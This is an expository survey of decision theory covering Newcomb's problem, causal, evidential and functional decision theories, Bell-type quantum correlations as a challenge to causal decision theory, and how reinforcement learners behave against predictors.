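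Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma matches the agent's action 80% of the time. If the match comes from the agent's procedure, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. But if the programs match only because the same company trained both, it isn't obvious that changing the agent's output would change the opponent's. If it wouldn't, defecting is better. The observed match rate would be 80% in both cases.

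In one attempt to do without a graph, the agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if my procedure outputs this, the result is that". However, in standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose a simple program always picks the low option, for a payoff of 1, when it could have had 2 from the medium option or 3 from the high one. Because the program never picks medium, the search can prove that if it picks medium, it gets 3. The search may therefore name medium as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein report that this error does not arise when the search procedure evaluates itself, but they say a satisfactory definition of what "would happen" is still missing.

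### One notation for several theories

MacDermott and colleagues show how these proposals fit together by giving every variable in a graph an extra cause, called its mechanism, which sets the probability of each value of the variable given its other causes. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does in each situation she might observe. In Newcomb's problem, this rule has one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction's mechanism, which influences the prediction. The rule has the same role as the disposition in the standard graph.

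An evidential agent conditions on her choice, which is evidence about her decision rule and so about the prediction. A causal agent sets her choice, which removes the arrow from her rule to her choice and doesn't change the prediction. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) sets the rule, which changes both her choice and the prediction.

The notation also separates two issues that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent takes her observations into account. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in its box only if it predicts that the player would take just that box on seeing the money. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a player who would take both boxes on seeing the million can expect $11,000, while one who would leave the $1,000 in that case can expect $990,010. An "updateless" agent chooses the rule with the best expected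 result before she sees anything, and then follows it.

The other issue is whether the graph's arrows stand for physical or logical influence. When an agent faces a copy of itself, a physical change to the agent's rule leaves the copy's rule unchanged, but a change to what their shared code computes changes both rules.

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
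|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT using observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |

CDT and the version of FDT in the bottom row use the same formula, which sets the action and conditions on what the agent has observed. They disagree about Newcomb's problem because CDT uses a graph of physical causes and this version of FDT uses a graph of logical ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest drawing the logical graph with an arrow from the choice to the rule, so that setting the choice changes the rule and, through it, the prediction.

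They also consider how an agent could learn the probabilities that each theory needs. For EDT, she could watch similar agents play. For CDT, she could assign choices to players at random, provided that the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, she would have to assign whole decision rules before the predictor made its prediction. No one has explained, even in principle, what observation or experiment would provide the probabilities for FDT. This is a serious gap, because without one, an agent could draw a logical arrow wherever she wanted a better result.

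### Should causes follow the evidence?

The proposals so far either keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" or add logical influence to it. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), the philosopher Huw Price instead questions how we decide that the choice doesn't influence the prediction.

He starts with a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Going by the chances, betting on heads has an expected value of $50 and betting on tails $25. Then a reliable source with a crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. The expected value of heads is now $1, and that of tails is $49.50. Lewis, who defended two-boxing, held that people with evidence of this kind should follow it rather than the chances.

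Price next lets the coin determine whether the opaque box holds the million, which it does if the coin lands tails. The source reveals that the coin lands tails for 99% of one-boxers and heads for 99% of two-boxers. One-boxing has an evidential value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Price argues that Lewis's advice about the crystal ball supports taking one box here, although his causal theory seems to recommend both. Lewis knew that cases of foreknowledge were difficult for decision theory and said he had no firm views about them.

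The philosopher Ned Hall treats chance as an expert on what the evidence supports. He would say that if the crystal ball is reliable, the chance of tails is not really 50%. Price extends this to causation. He proposes that B depends causally on A if an expert deliberating about A, and who cared about B, would give B a different probability on the assumption that she did A. The contents of the opaque box then depend causally on the player's choice, so CDT also recommends one-boxing. Price also rejects the two-boxer's claim that a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes.

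In everyday cases Price's definition gives the usual results. Someone who knows that she is pushing the barometer's needle gets no evidence about the weather, so the storm doesn't depend on what she does. Price uses the tickle defence to deny that a smoker can cause herself to lack a gene. He sides with the causalists in realistic cases like these and recommends one-boxing only in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem.

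On this definition the two formulas always give the same result, so only one criterion remains, essentially the evidential one with the added requirement that the agent's conditional probabilities be those of an expert. Price allows people to keep a notion of cause that can conflict with the evidence in strange cases, but says that it would then be rational to follow the evidence. A two-boxer can keep that notion of cause and deny that following the evidence is rational in those cases, so the original dispute remains.

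John, the prisoner who pays for red lights, is a difficult case for Price. If an expert in John's position would agree that paying is evidence of his release, then on Price's definition John's release causally depends on whether he pays, even though the coin has already determined it. Price could avoid this conclusion by showing that paying is not evidence about the coin from John's own point of view. Otherwise, causalists have good reason to keep the ordinary notion of cause, which explains why John is wasting his money, and a separate criterion based on it.

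## What if experience contradicts the causal graph?

A causal agent who keeps the ordinary notion of cause can still learn from experience. Her graph limits what she should expect to observe, so observations outside those limits show that the graph is wrong. One-boxers getting rich doesn't contradict the standard graph for Newcomb's problem, however often it happens, because the graph already predicts it. But some experiments in quantum physics do contradict the graph that most people would draw first.

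### A game that players win too often

In the CHSH game, named after the four physicists who in 1969 proposed the experiment it is based on, two players sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. In each round, a referee tosses a coin for each player to decide whether to show them red or green. Each player then answers +1 or −1. They win if their answers match, unless both saw green, in which case they win if their answers differ.

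The players can agree on a plan beforehand. Let a_r and a_g be the first player's answers to red and green, and b_r and b_g the second player's. A plan that always won would need:

a_r × b_r = 1

a_r × b_g = 1

a_g × b_r = 1

a_g × b_g = −1

Multiplying the four left-hand sides gives 1, because each answer appears twice, but multiplying the right-hand sides gives −1. So no plan can meet all four conditions. The best plans, such as always answering +1, meet three and win 75% of the time. Choosing among plans at random doesn't help, since the win rate is then an average of rates that are at most 75%.

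The players can do better if each has one particle from an entangled pair. The results of measuring the two particles are correlated in a way that depends on both measurements. Each player chooses her measurement based on her colour and answers with the result. According to quantum mechanics, the best possible win rate with this method is (2 + √2) / 4, or about 85.4%. Experiments have confirmed correlations above the limit for plans made in advance. The players still can't use the particles to send each other messages.

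The obvious graph has arrows from the players' shared past to both answers, and from each colour to that player's answer. It has no arrow between the rooms and none from the past to the colours. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that graphs like this limit how strong the correlations can be, and in the CHSH game they limit the win rate to 75%. A win rate of 85% over many rounds therefore rules the graph out.

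In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, the physicist Eric Cavalcanti considers four ways to replace the contradicted causal graph. All four fit the same data, but he argues that they give an agent who follows causal decision theory different probabilities to bet on.

| Account | What explains the correlation | Win rate for a causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal causation | One player's measurement influences the other's result | 85.4% |
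| Retrocausation | The measurements influence the particles' earlier state | 85.4% |
| Superdeterminism | Something in the past influences both the particles and the colours | At most 75% |
| Acausal correlation | Nothing causes it | At most 75% |

### Betting against the statistics

Cavalcanti turns this into a game show. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of boxes, each with a red and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble marked +1 or −1 and destroys the other marble. Her friend Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane and presses his buttons at random. The host, Bob, scores each pair of marbles by the rules of the CHSH game. Alice wins $1,000,000 if the four colour combinations are equally common and more than 85% of the pairs win. She can instead decline to play and take $1,000.

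Almost everyone who plays wins the million. With 100,000 pairs of boxes, a player with a true win rate of 85.4% would reach the required threshold more than 99% of the time. Bob explains that a single source made all the boxes, foresaw which buttons people would press, and marked the marbles accordingly.

If Alice believes him, she thinks the marks are already fixed when she chooses. The causal criterion then requires her to give each possible set of marks the same probability whichever buttons she considers pressing. The 75% limit therefore applies, so she declines and goes home with $1,000. More evidence wouldn't change her mind, because her graph already explains why the other players won.

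Cavalcanti argues that the same problem arises for anyone who gives even a tiny combined credence, ε, to superdeterminism and acausal correlation, the two accounts with the 75% limit. He measures success by a number F, which is 2 at a win rate of 75% and about 2.83 at 85.4%. Alice's expected F is then at most 2 × ε + 2.83 × (1 − ε), which is always below 2.83. He concludes that Bob can make her decline by setting the required F between that maximum and 2.83.

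The conclusion doesn't follow for an all-or-nothing prize. If ε is 0.1, Alice's expected F is about 2.75, below Bob's threshold of 2.8. But her causal probability of winning is still about 0.9, because she expects to exceed the threshold on the other two accounts. Playing is worth about $900,000, so she should turn down the $1,000. She would take the $1,000 instead of playing only if ε were above about 0.999.

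Bob can repair the argument by offering Alice more for not playing. At $950,000, she would stay out, although nearly everyone who plays wins $1,000,000. For any positive ε, some safe offer would keep her out. But that offer must exceed (1 − ε) × $1,000,000, so she gives up less than ε × $1,000,000 by taking it, which is less than a dollar if ε is one in a million.

### Whose choices did the source foresee?

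Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, find a different mistake in Cavalcanti's argument. They agree that entanglement is a problem for CDT, but object that he treats both players' choices as actions. Alice doesn't control Charlie's choices, so for her they are part of the state of the world, and she may take their correlation with the marbles into account.

Suppose the source foresaw only Charlie's choices. When it foresaw red, it marked all the marbles +1. When it foresaw green, it marked Charlie's green marble and Alice's red one +1, and Alice's green one −1. Every pair then wins whichever button Alice presses. Setting her choice doesn't change the link between Charlie's choice and the marbles, so a causal agent should play. If the source foresaw only Alice's choices, the 75% limit applies. Bob's explanation isn't detailed enough to show which probability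 Alice should use.

Alice could also let a machine choose her buttons. Her only action would then be to play, which doesn't break the link between the source and the machine's choices, so the causal criterion would now recommend playing. If she thinks the source foresees only what happens at her own boxes, she would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for the machine, although people who press the buttons themselves win just as often.

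Ahmed and Caulton avoid the problem of the second player by letting one person set both devices. Each device has a switch with three positions and displays "yes" or "no". The displays always match when the switches are in the same position, and match 25% of the time when they are in different positions. Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* describes a version in which the player chooses two different positions and then bets on whether the displays will be the same or different. A correct bet on "same" pays $2 and a correct bet on "different" pays $1. A bet on "same" is therefore worth $0.50 and a bet on "different" $0.75, going by the observed frequencies.

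Suppose the particles carry instructions that fix a reading for each position. With three positions and only two possible readings, at least two positions must match. The chances that positions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 match therefore add up to at least 1. If each chance is one third, both bets are worth about $0.67. If the chances differ, betting on "same" with the pair most likely to match is at least as good as any bet on "different". Raising the prize for "same" to $2.10 would break any tie without changing which bet wins more in practice.

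The observed 25% is below one third, so the instructions must be correlated with the positions that the player chooses. A causal agent has to ignore that correlation, as in Newcomb's problem, so she bets on "same". Ahmed and Caulton find this kind of conflict on three of the eight hypotheses they consider, and argue that any positive credence in one of them is enough to cause trouble. They concede that the conflict doesn't arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation.

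### Can a causal agent use the quantum probabilities?

Another of the three hypotheses is that there are no instructions and the correlation simply has no cause. Ahmed and Caulton then reason that if neither reading influences the other, their chances must be independent. Let x and y be the chances of "yes" on two devices in the same position. Since the displays always match:

x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y) = 1

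The only solutions are x = y = 0 and x = y = 1. In either case, each reading is certain in advance, as if the particles carried instructions, and the argument for betting on "same" holds again.

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that this contradicts the hypothesis, because someone who believes in correlations without causes doesn't believe that causally separate readings must have independent chances. In their view, CDT requires an agent to use the chances found in nature, and quantum theory gives these under any interpretation, so the causal agent also bets on "different".

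Schwarz agrees, and doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence. Suppose both switches were in position 3 and the experiment is over, but nobody has told you the result. You can now buy a bet that the displays match. Buying the bet doesn't influence the displays, but that is no reason to put the chance of a match at one half, because they certainly match.

Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They suggest that the chances could obey Bell's limit in each run but vary between runs, so that the long-run frequencies violate it. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's proof already allows for such variation. If the limit holds in every run, it also holds for the average, unless the variation is correlated with the switch positions.

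That exception is superdeterminism, where the reply is weaker. Koberinski and colleagues cite a theorem that rules out instructions that give every measurement a fixed result regardless of what else is measured. But if the source's instructions depended on the upcoming switch positions, they would only need to give the right results for those positions. The instructions for the chosen pair could then match a quarter of the time, and the causal agent would still bet on "same". So the argument against CDT succeeds only if the agent takes superdeterminism seriously, and Cavalcanti himself says that few people find it credible.

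She can't use the tickle defence, because the quantum hidden factors must be unobservable in principle. If the players could learn them, they could send messages faster than light.

A causalist can also revise the graph. If choosing a button reliably goes with winning, Alice could draw an arrow from her choice to the marbles and play. Whether she may do this depends on how causation relates to rational action. Price and Liu ask whether a causal connection between A and B makes it rational to do A to achieve B, or whether the connection is grounded in the fact that doing A is rational. On the second view, Alice's experience is a reason to revise her graph. On the first, which CDT seems to presuppose, she can keep the graph as long as it explains the data.

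Even on the first view, Alice's 75% is odd because no way of pressing a button would act as an intervention. The players could choose their buttons on a whim or by measuring radiation from the early universe, and on the superdeterministic account the source's output would still be correlated with their choices. P(storm | do(low)) matched how often storms would follow when the householder pushed the barometer's needle, but Alice's causal probability doesn't match how often anyone wins. This is a good reason not to bet on it, although a determined causalist could repeat Lewis's reply that the riches are reserved for the irrational.

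### Learning from rewards

Learning programs are a more practical case because they can be predictable in ways that people aren't. As Cavalcanti points out, anyone can predict what a program will do by running another copy with the same inputs.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to high rewards. A value-based learner estimates the reward for each action in each situation, in the simplest case by averaging past rewards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores by choosing at random.

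Suppose such a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that foresees its actual choice with 90% accuracy, even when the choice is random. One-boxing will average $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The learner will take one box, as the evidential criterion recommends, but it will do so without a causal graph. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports simulations of this kind, in which unmodified learners settled on the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

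The result changes if the predictor knows only the program's policy, meaning the probability of each action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider this version more realistic for AI, because someone who reads a program's code may learn the probabilities without foreseeing each random draw. (The first author is James Bell, not the physicist.)

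Let p be the probability that the program takes one box, and suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are then:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing averages $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of p, the probability of taking one box. But the average over both actions is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, so the best policy is to always take one box. If the learner's estimates keep up with changes in p, it will drift toward two-boxing, and the box will be empty more and more often. While random choices still lead it to take one box in 5% of rounds, it averages $50,950 a round, of which $50,000 comes from the box being full that often. Once it stops taking one box, it gets $1,000 a round.

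Random exploration works as an intervention here, like random assignment in a trial. At a fixed p, a random number decides what the program does, and the predictor foresaw only the odds, so the choice is independent of what is in the box. Exploration therefore correctly measures the effect of choosing an action under a fixed policy, but it can't measure the effect of changing the policy.

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. This randomized trial may show that careful driving is better. But if the car always drives carefully and people know this, they may cut it off more often, making journeys longer and careful driving less safe than in the trial.

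### Why a learner can't settle on one box

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions still look best given that the agent is following it. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes an action with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles.

Suppose the learner settles on a policy. Its estimates then approach the true average rewards under that policy. If another action had a higher average reward, its estimate would eventually be higher too, and the learner would switch to it. So every action the learner still takes must be among the best available, given the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets this condition.

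The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle, however. Imagine that it plays 1,000 rounds with p at 0.95 and 1,000 with p at 0.05. These are the expected results:

| | Rounds taking one box | Average reward | Rounds taking both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95 | 950 | $950,000 | 50 | $951,000 |
| p = 0.05 | 50 | $50,000 | 950 | $51,000 |
| All rounds | 1,000 | $905,000 | 1,000 | $96,000 |

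This is Simpson's paradox again, with p as the confounder. Two-boxing is better in each of the top two rows, but one-boxing looks far better in the bottom row, because the learner mostly took one box when the opaque box was usually full.

A learner that keeps a single running average for each action mixes the rows in this way. After the first 1,000 rounds, two-boxing is slightly ahead, so the learner switches and p drops to 0.05. The opaque box is now usually empty, so a typical round of two-boxing pays $1,000 and lowers that action's average from $951,000 to about $932,000. One-boxing is then ahead again, so the learner switches back. The results that Bell and colleagues prove about long-run frequencies do not rule out a learner that one-boxes in almost every round but never settles on it.

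A learner that stops exploring can also get stuck on one-boxing. If it never again takes both boxes, it won't discover that doing so would pay $1,000 more. Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions such a learner continues to take must pay equally well.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the next situation change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In the story Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city he predicted the traveller would choose. If Death knows only the traveller's probabilities and matches them, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. But a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't choose evenly, so its policy never settles.

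A ratifiable policy can also have a lower average payoff than one that isn't ratifiable. Bell and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. Always playing rock would produce only draws, for an average of 0. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so this policy isn't ratifiable. Playing all three equally is ratifiable but averages (1 + 0 − 10) / 3 = −3. In simulations, the learners kept shifting between actions. Bell and colleagues suspect that the learners never settle, but haven't proved it.

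### Valuing whole policies

One solution is to estimate the value of policies rather than actions. For example, a program could play 100 rounds with p at 1 and then 100 with p at 0. It would average $1,000,000 in the first set and $1,000 in the second, and so learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues mention earlier studies in which learners of this kind reach the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider. A causal agent could also approve of this approach, provided the program sets its policy before the predictor examines it. But there are usually far more policies than actions, and Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical the approach is.

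Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, draw a similar distinction for an agent that already has a model of its environment. The model includes a hidden state that influences both what the agent does and what it observes. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. The agent can treat either only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence about what it will observe next.

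Suppose half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them like cats, and 80% of those with the parasite would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of the others. An agent intends to pet a kitten tomorrow, purely for pleasure. Today it can pay $4 for a bet that immediately pays $10 if the agent is healthy, meaning free of the parasite. If buying the bet is no evidence about its health, an agent that conditions only on its next action puts its chance of being healthy at 0.5. It values the bet at $5 and buys it. An agent that also conditions on petting the kitten tomorrow puts the chance at 0.2, values the bet at $2 and declines.

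CDT has only one natural extension, because setting tomorrow's action from outside would give no evidence about today's observations. The causal agent also values the bet at $5. But Everitt and colleagues let all their agents treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state. After petting the kitten, even the causal agent should think it more likely that it has the parasite. A causal agent can therefore learn about itself from its past actions while ignoring the evidence its next choice would provide.

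What an agent learns depends on the source of its reward as well as its learning method. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and argues that two decision theories guide their behaviour, the agent's own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. For example, a program might face a predictor that foresees the act itself. If the program receives the cash in the boxes as its reward, it learns to take one box. If an overseer instead scores each choice by its causal value before anyone opens the boxes, taking both always scores $1,000 more, so the same program learns to do that.

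Researchers are still looking for learners that can handle predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent considers a range of probability distributions rather than a single one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. The implementation covers problems with a finite number of outcomes in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one choice to the next, such as slot machines and repeated versions of Newcomb's problem.
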